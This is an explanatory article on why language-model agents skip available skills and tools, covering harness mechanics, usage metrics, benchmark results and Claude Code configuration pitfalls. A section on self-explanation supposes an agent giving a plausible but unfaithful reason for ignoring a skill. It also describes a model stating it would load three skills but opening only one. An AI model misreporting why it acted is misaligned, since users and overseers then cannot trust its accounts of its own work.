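# Why language model agents leave skills and tools unused, and whether their explanations can be trusted

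## How does an agent choose a skill or a tool?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. These actions are carried out with tools, which are functions such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. Since late 2025 many agents have also had skills, which are folders of written instructions that the model can open when a task calls for them. Agents often don't use a tool or skill that would help, and a user who asks the model why usually gets a fluent answer that may have little to do with the cause.

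### From a request to a call

Suppose an employee gives an agent a folder of receipts and asks it to prepare her expense claim for March. Her company has given the agent a skill that covers the company's expense rules and a tool that converts currencies. One of the receipts is in Swiss francs.

Before the model runs at all, another program has work to do. This is the harness, the software that builds the model's context (all the text the model receives), lists the skills and tools and carries out the calls. The Agent Skills guide for developers, on the site that hosts the specification of the skill format, sets out the usual routine. At the start of a session the harness scans certain directories for folders that contain a file with the exact name SKILL.md. It reads the header of each such file, stores the name, the description and the file's location, and writes them into a list for the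 model. The header of the expenses skill might look like this:

```yaml
---
name: expense-claims
description: Prepare staff expense claims from receipts under the company's categories, limits and approval rules. Use when someone wants to be paid back for travel, meals or equipment.
---
```

A tool reaches the model in a different form. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a reference page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the required parts as a name, a plain-text description and a schema for the inputs. For the currency tool:

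```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Converts an amount between two currencies at the official rate for a given date. Use it for any receipt in a foreign currency.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. CHF"},
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. EUR"},
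      "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to", "date"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's servers convert the tool definitions into text in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. The list of skills often goes there too, though some harnesses put it in the description of a special tool for opening skills. The employee's request follows, so the model receives one long document in which the expenses skill takes up a couple of lines.

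The model then generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one token and appends it. A tool call is a stretch of this output in an agreed format, with the tool's name and arguments. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, other software executes the request, and the result is added to the conversation. For the Swiss receipt, the model would emit a call to convert_currency with the amount, the two currency codes and the date. The harness would run the conversion, add the answer to the context and start the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when a response contains no call.

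Opening a skill works the same way, because it is a tool call. The model either reads SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool or calls a dedicated tool with the skill's name. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which accompanied the launch of the format, walks through an example in which the model reads the main file of a PDF skill with a shell command, then reads a second file about forms before starting the user's task. Agent Skills reports that most harnesses rely on the model's own judgment rather than a rule that matches keywords in the request against the descriptions.

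This makes it hard to find out why an agent skipped a skill or tool. The log contains the text the model generated instead of the call, perhaps a command that lists the receipts, but no record of the program considering the expenses skill and rejecting it. Chance also plays a part, since the software usually samples from the probabilities. If the tokens that begin the call have a probability of 0.3 at some point, the agent will open the skill there in about three runs out of ten, though in the other runs it may still open it on a later turn.

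By default, the model chooses whether to use a skill or tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's described capability and the answer is not already in the context, and responds directly for stable knowledge, creative work and conversation. This is only a tendency, and developers can shift it with a sentence in the system prompt. They can also override the model's choice with a setting in Claude's programming interface that forbids tool calls, requires some call or requires a particular one, although several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests that force a call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can type a skill's name after a slash, and the harness inserts the skill's full instructions.

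### What the model sees before it opens a skill

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December, so that the same skill folder could work with agents from different companies. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of public skills that rose from 2,179 on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February.

A conventional tool definition gives the model everything it needs for a call from the outset, whereas a skill loads in stages, a design called progressive disclosure. Agent Skills' *Specification* describes three stages. The name (at most 64 characters) and description (at most 1,024 characters) enter the context at startup and take up roughly 100 tokens per skill. The body of SKILL.md, with a recommended limit of 5,000 tokens, loads when the agent opens the skill. The agent loads any other files, such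 as scripts or reference documents, only when it needs them. With twenty skills installed, the metadata takes up about 2,000 tokens, while the full instructions could take up 100,000.

The drawback of this saving, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that the agent has only the metadata to go on when it decides whether to load a skill. Suppose the company reimburses foreign receipts at the exchange rate on the day of payment and rejects any claim that uses another rate, but this rule appears only in the body of the expenses skill. A model that can already write a passable expense claim has to open the skill to learn that its version would be rejected. This is less of a problem with tools, because the consequence of not calling one is often plain. Without the exchange rate, for example, the model can't convert the Swiss receipt to euros.

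In the usual arrangement, which Liu and colleagues call implicit routing, the model chooses skills while it is also planning, reading files and carrying out the task. In explicit selection, the model gets the task and the list of skills in a separate step, where it only has to name the relevant ones. Researchers can run both on the same task and list. If the model names a skill in the separate step but never opens it during the work, the metadata was at least enough for the model to recognise the skill as relevant.

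Tools have since moved some way towards the same design. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) presented beta features that let Claude discover tools dynamically. An agent can now work with thousands of tools by loading their definitions on demand, but, as with skills, it has to look for something whose details are not yet in its context. Tools and skills also differ in how much Claude has been trained to use them. Anthropic publishes fixed definitions for a few common tools, including the shell and the text editor, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them, so Claude calls them more reliably than custom equivalents. Claude has had no such training on a company's own skill. This probably tilts the choice towards the shell, but Anthropic compares these tools only with other tools, not with skills.

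### Four places where use can fail

A skill helps only if it appears in the model's context, the model recognizes that it is relevant to the task, the agent makes a call to open it, and the agent then applies what it reads. Any of these steps can fail, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a better description does not help if the harness never listed the skill.

Sometimes a model doesn't choose a skill because it can't see it. Agent Skills advises harnesses to skip any skill that has no description and to hide any skill the user has disabled. To the user, this looks the same as the model seeing a skill and not using it. The only way to tell the difference is to inspect what the harness sent to the model.

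A model may fail to recognise that a visible skill is relevant. An employee who writes "can you work out what I'm owed for Zurich?" uses none of the words in the description above, so the model has to infer the connection. The description may also be too thin to support that inference, as in the specification's example of a poor one, "Helps with PDFs." Need matters too. According to the Agent Skills advice on testing descriptions, agents typically consult skills only for tasks they can't handle alone, so an agent asked simply to read a PDF may not open a PDF skill even if its description matches perfectly. Whether that is a failure depends on what the skill would have added.

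Agents also sometimes recognise a skill but do not open it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GLM-5 was given a task on adaptive cruise control and instructed to consider skills before starting. It wrote that it would load three, for control loops, vehicle dynamics and performance metrics, but it opened only the one for control loops, and the run failed. We cannot tell from a single trace whether the other two skills would have prevented the failure, but it is clear that a model can state an intention to open a skill without making the call that opens it. A working group at the Agentic AI Foundation is studying how to deliver skills over a common protocol for connecting models to tools. In its early experiments, models often ignored available skills and tried the tools directly, sometimes failing before they found the skill. Those models may not have recognised that the skills were relevant,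 or they may have recognised it and continued without them. We cannot tell which from their behaviour alone.

Opening a skill only adds its text to the context, and the agent can still ignore that text or apply it badly. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a skill triggering shows only that Claude found it, and describes cases in which Claude follows a skill in its first response but stops later. One cause is that the harness may keep only the beginning of the skill's text when it summarises a long conversation to save space.

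The skill itself can also cause misapplication. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skill set-ups. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed with a given skill but passed without it or with a similar one. In 86 of these, the agent had wrongly implemented or left out something the task required, typically under the influence of a skill that looked relevant. Because the researchers searched for failures, these figures do not measure how often skills do harm, but they make it unsafe to assume that opening a relevant-looking skill helped the agent.

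### Counting what agents open

Three measures recur in studies of skill use. Loaded-skill recall is the share of the relevant skills that the agent opened during a run. Liu and colleagues write this as |G ∩ L| / |G|, where G is the set of skills relevant to the task and L is the set that the agent opened. The zero-load rate is the percentage of runs in which the agent opened no skills. Trigger rate, which Agent Skills recommends to skill authors, is the fraction of repeated runs of the same request in which the agent opened a particular skill.

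Say that two installed skills are relevant to the expense claim, expense-claims and receipt-reader, and that the agent attempts the task four times.

| Run | Skills opened | Loaded-skill recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expense-claims, receipt-reader | 100% |
| 2 | expense-claims | 50% |
| 3 | none | 0% |
| 4 | expense-claims, calendar | 50% |

Average recall is 50% and the zero-load rate is 25%. The trigger rate is 75% for expense-claims and 25% for receipt-reader. Opening the irrelevant calendar skill in run 4 does not lower recall, so researchers also report precision, the share of opened skills that were relevant.

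Recall should be read alongside the zero-load rate, because agents with the same recall can behave differently. If two skills are relevant, an agent that opens exactly one of them on every run has a recall of 50%, and so does an agent that opens both on half its runs and neither on the rest. Their zero-load rates are 0% and 50%. Calculating recall also requires someone to decide first which skills are relevant. Liu and colleagues use a benchmark that supplies suitable skills with each task. Because an agent can succeed without the skills, they measure success separately, with a program that checks the finished work. When no installed skill is relevant, recall is undefined and the agent is correct to open nothing.

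Trigger rates are noisy when there are few runs. Agent Skills suggests starting with three runs per request and passing a relevant skill if its trigger rate exceeds 0.5, which means the agent must open it in at least two of the three runs. If the agent has a 0.6 probability of opening the skill on each run, the skill will pass with a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 0.65, so it would fail roughly one test in three.

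### Evidence about why

Counts of this kind show that an agent did not use an available skill, but not why. To find the reason, researchers study the model's internal workings and what the model writes about its own choices.

A language model represents each token at each of its layers as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Information that a request calls for a tool can therefore affect what the model generates only if the activations contain it.

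A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a request needs a tool. The researcher collects activations from many requests whose labels are known. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the list of activations for a request, is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe sorts new requests correctly, the activations carry information that separates the groups, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. This does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may also depend on something that is merely correlated with the label, such as the length of the request.

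Activation steering changes a model's activations to test what can influence its choice. The researcher takes a direction v, often the probe's weights or the difference between the two groups' average activations, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. If tool calls become more frequent as α grows, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, then v can influence the choice. But a large α may put the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so a steering result does not by itself establish what caused the choice in an unaltered run.

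Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or make a call. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so this reasoning can affect the choice. If a model writes that company rules apply and that it should check the skill, it becomes more likely to open the skill, though the cruise-control run shows that it may still not do so. A model can also make a call without writing any reasoning first. According to Anthropic, when a developer forces a particular tool on a Claude model that allows it, the response starts with the call and contains no thinking beforehand.

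Reasoning of this sort is one form of self-explanation, a statement by the model, before, during or after a choice, of why it made it. Such a statement is plausible if it would convince a sensible reader, and faithful if it names what drove the choice. Suppose the employee asks why the agent ignored the expenses skill, and it replies that the claim was simple enough to handle directly. If a fault in the harness had in fact dropped the skill from the list, the reply is plausible but unfaithful. An experiment can expose this by restoring the skill to the list, leaving the claim unchanged, and checking whether the agent now opens the skill. A faithful explanation may also sound odd, for example that the agent would have opened the skill if the request had contained the word "receipts". The model produces its reply in the same way as any other text, from a context that contains the request, the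 list and the agent's actions, but no record of why it produced one continuation rather than another. Whether it can also draw on traces of its earlier internal computation is an empirical question.

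## How often do agents leave a useful skill unused?

When researchers gave agents a suitable skill and let them decide whether to open it, the agents opened no skill in 14% to 100% of runs, depending on the test. In three separate tests of Anthropic's Claude Code, the rate was 38%, about 48% and 59%. The rate depends on the model, the harness, the skills and the method of counting, so no single figure describes agents in general.

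### Vercel's test on Next.js

In January 2026 Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested whether a skill could help coding agents use programming interfaces too new to appear in their training data. Next.js 16 had introduced several, and an agent without information about them falls back on older patterns or writes incorrect code. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares four set-ups, in which the agent had no documentation, a skill containing the documentation, the same skill plus an instruction to use it, or an index of the documentation in a file called AGENTS.md. The harness puts the file's text into the context on every turn, so the agent never has to choose to open it.

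| Set-up | Overall pass rate | Build | Lint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill and instruction | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the instruction, the agent left the skill unused in 56% of cases and did no better overall than it did with no documentation. With the instruction, it invoked the skill in more than 95% of cases.

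Vercel ran this test itself and doesn't name the model or the harness or give the number of tasks. The suite probably had 19 tasks, because every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 19 (53% is 10 and 79% is 15). Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, since the test score fell from 63% to 58%, but with 19 tasks that would be a difference of one task. The 56% doesn't match any whole number out of 19, so it must have a different denominator, perhaps from repeated runs or an earlier version of the suite, which Vercel rewrote along the way.

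It is also odd that the skill brought no gain, given that the agent invoked it in the other 44% of cases. Invoking it in 95% of cases raised the pass rate by 26 points, so one might expect invoking it in 44% to raise the rate by about 12 points, or roughly two tasks out of 19. Chance could easily hide a gain of that size in such a small suite. Or the agent may have tended to invoke the skill on tasks where it made no difference.

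The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel told the agent that it "MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, relied on its patterns and missed details of the project. It did better when told to explore the project before invoking the skill. On a caching task, both wordings led to a correct page, but only the second led the agent to make the required change to the project's configuration file. Vercel doesn't report a pass rate for each wording, so it's hard to tell how large the effect was across the suite.

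### Counts from other tests of Claude Code

A much larger count comes from *A Proposed Framework For Evaluating Skills* (Shaposhnikov, 2026). Shaposhnikov works at Tessl, which offers a platform for evaluating skills and so has an interest in showing that they need evaluation. He took several hundred public skills from Tessl's registry and used a model to write up to five coding tasks for each. Automated reviewers then removed tasks that gave away the skill's contents or that a competent agent could do equally well without the skill.

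Claude Code attempted 2,286 of these tasks with the relevant skill installed. When it could choose whether to use the skill, it did so in 929 tasks (41%). When the prompt required the skill, it used it in 2,240 (98%). The skills were therefore available and working in nearly every case, so faulty installation can explain very little of the gap. However, Shaposhnikov built every task around the contents of a skill, so the 41% applies to cases where a skill is clearly relevant and doesn't measure how often such cases arise in ordinary work. The wider study used Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, but he doesn't specify which of them produced these counts.

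A developer's blog post, *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, found similar rates on a small scale. The developer gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, four skills for the web framework Svelte and 22 prompts that each matched one of them. The agent activated a skill on 12 prompts in the first round and 11 in the second, and it never picked the wrong one. When the developer added an instruction to judge each skill "yes" or "no" before starting work, the agent activated the right skill on all 22 prompts in both rounds.

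This suggests that the names and descriptions were good enough for the model to match skills to requests, but that it often started work without checking for a match. The instruction was less reliable on 24 harder prompts, some of which called for several skills or none. The agent got 18 of them right. The test may also overstate how often agents skip skills, because the developer stopped each run after one turn or 20 seconds, so an agent that would have opened the skill later was counted as skipping it.

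People usually work with an agent over several messages, which gives it more chances to notice a skill. *Your AI Skills Setup Is Probably Wrong*, a post by the software consultancy Codeminer42, reports a test of this with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, using five sessions of three or four requests each. In one session, the user asked the agent to write a function to validate email addresses, asked it to extend the function, reported a bug, and then asked it to reorganise the code. The skills covered working methods, such as writing tests before code or debugging systematically.

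With no reminder, the agent opened a skill in one of the five sessions. Adding a single line to the project's instruction file, telling the agent to invoke the relevant skill before coding, raised this to four. A plugin that inserts a much more forceful instruction at the start of each session raised it to five. Codeminer42 counts by turn instead and reports 1, 5 and 10 invocations out of 15 turns for the three setups, although its tables list 17 turns. Counting by session seems fairer, since an agent doesn't need to reopen instructions already in its context. In Codeminer42's single-prompt tests, which were similar to Vercel's, the agent never opened a skill without being told to.

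### Loading under more realistic conditions

The tests above gave the agent the right skill directly. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (April 2026) studied what happens when that help is gradually removed. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *Lost in Implicit Routing*.) They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose creators wrote skills for each task, and ran every task three times in each setting. In the easiest of the three settings below, the agent had those skills in its environment. In the next, it had to search for skills in a collection of about 34,000 that included them. In the hardest, the researchers removed those skills from the collection, leaving only general ones. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent loaded at least one skill.

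| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2 | Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written skills supplied | 62.2% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Search, purpose-written skills included | 44.4% | 69.7% | 65.5% |
| Search, general skills only | 16.3% | 37.7% | 54.8% |

Claude's zero-load rate rose from 38% to 56% to 84% across the three settings. Only the first figure cleanly measures how often the agent left a useful skill unused. In the second setting, the agent's search sometimes failed to find the right skills, so it could not have loaded them. In the third, nobody had written a skill for the task, and not loading the general ones may have been sensible. Kimi and Qwen passed slightly fewer tasks in that setting than with no skills available.

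The zero-load rate also excludes runs where the agent loaded only some of the useful skills. When given the purpose-written skills, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. With irrelevant skills added to bring the total to five, that share fell to 31%.

Liu, Ji and colleagues take Kimi's higher loading rate as a sign that the harness strongly influences loading. That may be true, but each model ran only in its own harness, so the experiment can't separate the harness's effect from the model's.

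*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a lower figure, but that figure measures something else. The study compared 528 runs that had a skill with runs of the same tasks that had none, and used a language model to label the main behaviour in each run. The runs appear to come from GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, since the numbers of tasks match that part of the study. The labelling model marked 10.0% of the runs with a skill as misapplying or ignoring the skill's guidance. It gave the same label to 0.8% of the runs without a skill, presumably by mistake.

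This 10.0% combines agents that disregarded a skill with agents that followed one badly, so it is not an omission rate. It also probably excludes agents that ignored the skill and still completed the task, because each run received only one label and there were separate labels for success.

### Why task success hides omission

An agent can succeed without a skill, so success doesn't show whether it invoked or followed one, as Lee, Lulla and colleagues point out in *Skill Roulette* (2026). In tests by Liu, Ji and colleagues, Claude passed 51.2% of runs when it could choose which purpose-written skills to load and 55.4% when it was instructed to load them all. It left at least one of those skills unopened in about half of the runs where it could choose, yet its pass rate in those conditions was only about four points lower, and chance may account for part of that gap. The gap was small partly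 because Claude passed 35.4% of runs with no skills at all. It was almost ten points for Qwen and close to zero for Kimi, even though Kimi skipped skills in one run out of seven.

Agents can also open more skills without completing more tasks. In the setting with only general skills, the researchers had Claude rewrite the skills it had found so that they suited the task, then make a fresh attempt. The share of runs in which it loaded a skill rose from 16.3% to 61.1%, but its pass rate barely changed, going from 38.4% to 37.9%. The rewritten skills were evidently more attractive to the model, but they didn't contain what the tasks required.

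Jiang and colleagues found a similar disconnect when they increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100 for GPT-5.4 in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in Google's Gemini CLI. On average, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Much of the drop came from agents opening many extra skills. With 100 available, they still opened between 54% and 74% of the relevant ones, depending on the conditions. Some of the extra skills may have helped, since a skill for a related task can contain useful steps.

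Leaving a skill unused lowers the score when the skill contains something the model doesn't know and the checks test for it. Shaposhnikov graded whether the finished work followed guidance specific to the skill, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 20 percentage points higher when the prompt told it to use the skill than when it had no skill. Likewise, if the Zurich expense claim used the wrong day's exchange rate, it would pass a check that the amounts add up but fail a check against the company's rules.

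### Is text that is always in context better?

Vercel's index in AGENTS.md got a perfect score, which the company attributes mainly to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look anything up. That explanation is only partly right, because the index was an 8 KB list of where to find the documentation and the agent still had to open the files. The index also came with an instruction to prefer retrieved documentation to knowledge from training, which the plain skill lacked. The test therefore can't separate the effects of the index, the instruction and having both in view on every turn.

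Codeminer42's test gives some support to the idea that what matters is whether the guidance is in the model's context. As well as testing skills, the consultancy put equivalent guidelines in the file that Claude Code always loads. It then checked on four tasks whether the agent wrote tests before code, as the guidelines required. The agent did so on all four when the guidelines were always in context, on all four with the plugin that pushed it to open skills, and on one with plain skills. The guidance seems to have worked equally well by either route once it reached the model, though four tasks are very few.

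Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* compares two sources that the agent has to request, so it is not a second test of the same question. Wix, which makes a platform for building websites, gave agents either its online documentation or its skills. On tasks that used its command-line tools, agents completed 85% with improved documentation and 78% with skills. On tasks that used its web interfaces, they completed 80% with each.

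Wix had corrected the documentation after studying where agents failed, but some of the skills contained errors, such as a code sample with a missing line that stopped the program from building. The documentation therefore had an advantage unrelated to how the text reaches the agent. Where a skill was accurate, agents used 30% to 50% fewer tokens than with the documentation. The completion rates are also weak evidence, because each agent judged its own work. Wix doesn't name the model or report how often agents opened the skills.

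*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, ICLR 2026) poses a stronger challenge to always-present text. It tested several coding agents on real software issues, with and without a context file written by either a language model or the project's developers. The agents generally followed the instructions in the context files, running more tests and looking through more files. But the context files did not improve success rates, and they raised the cost of running the model by more than 20%.

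These results are compatible with Vercel's. Vercel chose tasks that depended on facts missing from the models' training data and put a guide to those facts in the context. The files that Gloaguen and colleagues studied included unnecessary requirements, which they conclude made the tasks harder. They recommend including only minimal requirements in such files. An agent doesn't have to choose to open text that is already in its context, but it has to process that text on every task, including those the text doesn't help with. Vercel still recommends skills for specific procedures that a user starts deliberately, such as upgrading a project to a new version.

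### Newer models

None of these figures covers a model released since summer 2026. Lee and colleagues have registered a plan for 20,400 trials on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but have not yet reported results. They will run each model in four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi), which should give a better idea than earlier work of how much the harness matters. The trials will also vary the skill's name and description, the other skills installed, the instructions and the task wording, with ten repetitions of most conditions.

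However, the study won't measure how often these models leave skills unused in general. Before the main trials, the researchers will revise their tasks and skills until Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 opens the right skill in 60 runs out of 60. An agent that opens the right skill 95% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing that test (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the starting rate in that set-up will be close to 100% by design. This makes it easier to see what lowers the rate. But with ten runs in each of two conditions, only a difference of at least 40 percentage points will count as statistically significant, so the study could miss smaller effects that matter to someone who relies on a skill every day.

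## Can a skill be missing from what the model sees?

Yes, an installed skill can be missing, because installation only puts a folder on disk and the model receives only what the harness passes on from it. The harness can omit the skill's entry, reduce it to a bare name or cut off the end of its description, often without warning the user.

Claude Code has the most detailed documentation of these rules. Its main reference, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, is undated and changes often, so the Claude Code limits below are as of 24 November 2026 unless another date is given.

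### Headers that fail to parse

The header of SKILL.md is a block of YAML, a plain-text format for named fields, between two lines of three hyphens. Claude Code reads the header only if the opening hyphens are on the file's first line. If a blank line comes first, Claude Code treats the whole file as instructions. According to *whyskill*, a program that checks skills against Anthropic's documentation of September 2026, the same thing happens if the file starts with a byte order mark, an invisible character that some editors add.

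When a skill has no description, Claude Code gives the model the first non-empty line of the instructions instead. In a file with a stray blank line at the top, that line would be the three hyphens that open the header. In the 25 August version of Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the fallback was the first paragraph, which in the same file would usually be the whole header, including the description. If Claude Code applies these rules literally, a stray blank line now hides a description that the model would usually still have received in August. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case.

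A header can also start in the right place but contain a YAML error, such as an unquoted description that includes a colon followed by a space. Claude Code then loads the instructions with every header field empty. A user who types /expense-claims still gets the full skill, so it seems to work, but the model has no description to match against a request. The error message appears only in debug mode.

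Smaller mistakes can make Claude Code skip part of the header, because it ignores any field it doesn't recognise and reports no error. Most field names use hyphens, but the optional field for trigger phrases is when_to_use, so if an author writes when-to-use, Claude Code ignores that text. Uploading the same file to claude.ai, Anthropic's web app, fails with an error that names the unexpected field.

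### Descriptions over the permitted length

The limits differ between harnesses. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices*, for its developer platform, and Awesome Copilot's *agent skills*, a guide for users of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, give the same maximum for descriptions as the Agent Skills specification. Claude Code has a higher limit for the text in its listing.

| Where the limit applies | Date of version | Name | Description |
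|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills specification | 24 October 2026 | 1–64 characters | 1–1,024 characters |
| Anthropic's developer platform | undated | up to 64 characters | up to 1,024 characters |
| GitHub Copilot | undated | up to 64 characters | 10–1,024 characters |
| Claude Code's listing | 24 November 2026 | optional, defaults to the folder name | up to 1,536 characters, shared with when_to_use |

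A 1,300-character description would appear in full in Claude Code but exceed the specification's limit, so a harness that enforces the specification could reject the skill. Authors can cross the limit without noticing. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* warns that descriptions tend to grow as authors revise them to cover requests the agent missed.

### When the cut removes the trigger phrases

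If a skill's description exceeds Claude Code's own limit, Claude Code includes the first 1,536 characters in the listing and leaves out the rest, rather than rejecting the description. When a description explains what the skill covers before saying when to use it, the cut can remove the part about when to use it.

Suppose the author of the expenses skill spends 1,600 characters on categories and limits, then adds "Use when someone wants to be paid back for travel, meals or equipment." With the space before that sentence, the description has 1,671 characters, which is 135 too many. The model receives something like this, with the middle of the list left out here:

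```text
expense-claims: Prepares staff expense claims under the company's
categories, limits and approval rules. Covers rail, air and taxi fares,
mileage, hotel ceilings by city, [...] conference fees, visa costs, vaccina
```

The model doesn't see the last 64 characters of the list or any of the "use when" sentence. When the employee asks what she is owed for Zurich, the model has to connect her question to a list of fares and hotel ceilings. It may well manage, but it has to do so without the sentence written to help it make that connection.

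Suppose the author sees a low trigger rate and changes the last sentence to "Use whenever anyone asks what they are owed." The first 1,536 characters haven't changed, so the model receives the same text and computes the same probabilities, whatever the new sentence says. Moving the sentence to the when_to_use field doesn't help either, because Claude Code appends that field to the description and applies one limit to both. The author has to shorten or reorder the earlier text, or raise the limit in the settings.

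A small test can hide this. If the agent opens the skill in half of all runs whichever wording is used, and the author tries each wording three times, the new wording will score higher about 34% of the time by chance.

In a similar case from the sample output of *whyskill*, a skill has 1,674 characters of listing text, and Claude Code drops 138 of them, including all the trigger phrases. The program's documentation calls such a skill "undescribed" from the model's point of view. That is an overstatement, since the model still gets 1,536 characters about what the skill does, and the documentation gives no trigger rates to show how much the loss matters.

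### The shared budget

A list of skills can be too long even when every description is within its own limit. *claude code skills not triggering* (2025) reports that in December 2025, version 2.0.70 of Claude Code allowed 15,000 characters, or about 4,000 tokens, for all skill and command descriptions together. Claude Code left out the skills that didn't fit, without a warning, so the model couldn't see them. It also instructed the model never to use a skill that wasn't on the list, an instruction that *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) had reproduced in October.

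Claude Code now keeps every name on the list and drops descriptions instead. The list's budget is 1% of the model's context window, the most text the model can take in. A 200,000-token window gives a budget of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 characters at the December ratio. About five maximum-length descriptions would fill it, as would about twenty skills at 100 tokens each, the length expected in Agent Skills.

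The skills that the user invokes least lose their descriptions first. This protects skills in regular use but probably hurts new ones, which have no history of use and so are among the first to lose their descriptions. The agent is then less likely to open them. A user could presumably break this cycle by invoking a new skill by name a few times.

In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, a developer had 84 skills installed, but the model received only the names of five of them, including swiftui and web-performance, even though their files contained good descriptions. The developer found the problem by accident and confirmed the cause when a fix resolved it. The post claims that these skills could never activate on their own, but it reports no test of this, and the model can still infer something about a skill from a name like web-performance.

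The developer saw no error, warning or log line. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does write a warning when the list exceeds its budget, but only to the debug log. Before version 2.1.196, Claude Code's display of context use was also misleading because it counted the full text of every description, including text the model never received.

### Skills with the same name

Suppose the company keeps its expense-claims skill in a project's repository, and the employee has an older skill of the same name in her personal folder. Claude Code runs the personal one. Organisation-wide skills take precedence over personal skills, which take precedence over project skills. *whyskill* points out that most project configuration overrides personal configuration instead.

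This fault is hard to spot because the log shows the agent opening expense-claims, apparently the right skill. If the agent then doesn't follow the company's exchange-rate rule, it seems to have misapplied the skill, but the rule was never in its context.

Some name clashes are harmless. A skill from a plugin (an installable package of extensions) carries the plugin's name as a prefix, so it stays available beside a skill with the same short name. Skills in a subdirectory also stay available, but if the session starts above that directory, they load only once the agent reads or edits a file there. *whyskill* treats names that differ only in case or spacing as clashes. Anthropic documents this rule only for skills that Claude Code downloads from a user's claude.ai account, so it may not apply to other skills.

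### Settings that withhold a skill

A skill's author can withhold it from the model by setting `disable-model-invocation` to `true` in the header. Anthropic recommends this for actions with side effects, such as deploying software. The setting removes the skill's description from the context. If the model tries to call the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and returns an instruction not to reproduce the steps another way. The user can still run the skill by typing its name, so a colleague who doesn't know about the setting may think the agent is overlooking the skill.

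Other settings don't appear in SKILL.md. In Claude Code's skills menu, the space bar switches a skill between four states. One shows the model the skill's name and description, one shows only the name, and two show nothing. Anthropic's *Skills overview* notes that skills don't work in Claude's apps unless code execution is enabled. The SKILL.md header can also restrict a skill to certain files. In an example from *whyskill*, the file pattern refers to a folder called "component" but the real folder is "components", so the skill never becomes available.

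Updates can change these permissions too. Before version 2.1.215 of Claude Code, the model could choose on its own to run /verify, a built-in skill that checks code changes in the running app. Since then, only the user has been able to start it. Someone who relied on the old behaviour would have seen the agent stop using the skill, although neither the model nor the user's files had changed.

### Interactive and scripted runs

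Claude Code can also run without a person at the keyboard, for example when a script starts it with a prompt or when it works through a scheduled task in the cloud. The skills it loads depend on where it runs and how it signs in. The usual pattern is as follows:

| Type of run | Personal folder | Project repository | claude.ai account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, signed in to claude.ai | yes | yes | yes |
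| Terminal or script, using an API key | yes | yes | no |
| Cloud session | no | yes | yes |

Scripts often use an API key, a credential for programs, instead of a personal login. Claude Code downloads account skills in the background, so a short scripted run can finish before a new skill arrives, unless the user has set it to wait. A skill that the user names can also fail to load. At the terminal prompt, "/write-tests /fix-issue 123" loads both skills, but in a scripted run Claude Code loads only the first and passes the rest of the line to it as input.

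These differences can distort measurements. The sample script that Agent Skills offers for measuring trigger rates starts Claude Code in its scripted mode. If an author runs it with an API key, a skill stored only in a claude.ai account will have a measured trigger rate of 0%, even if it works well in the author's terminal sessions.

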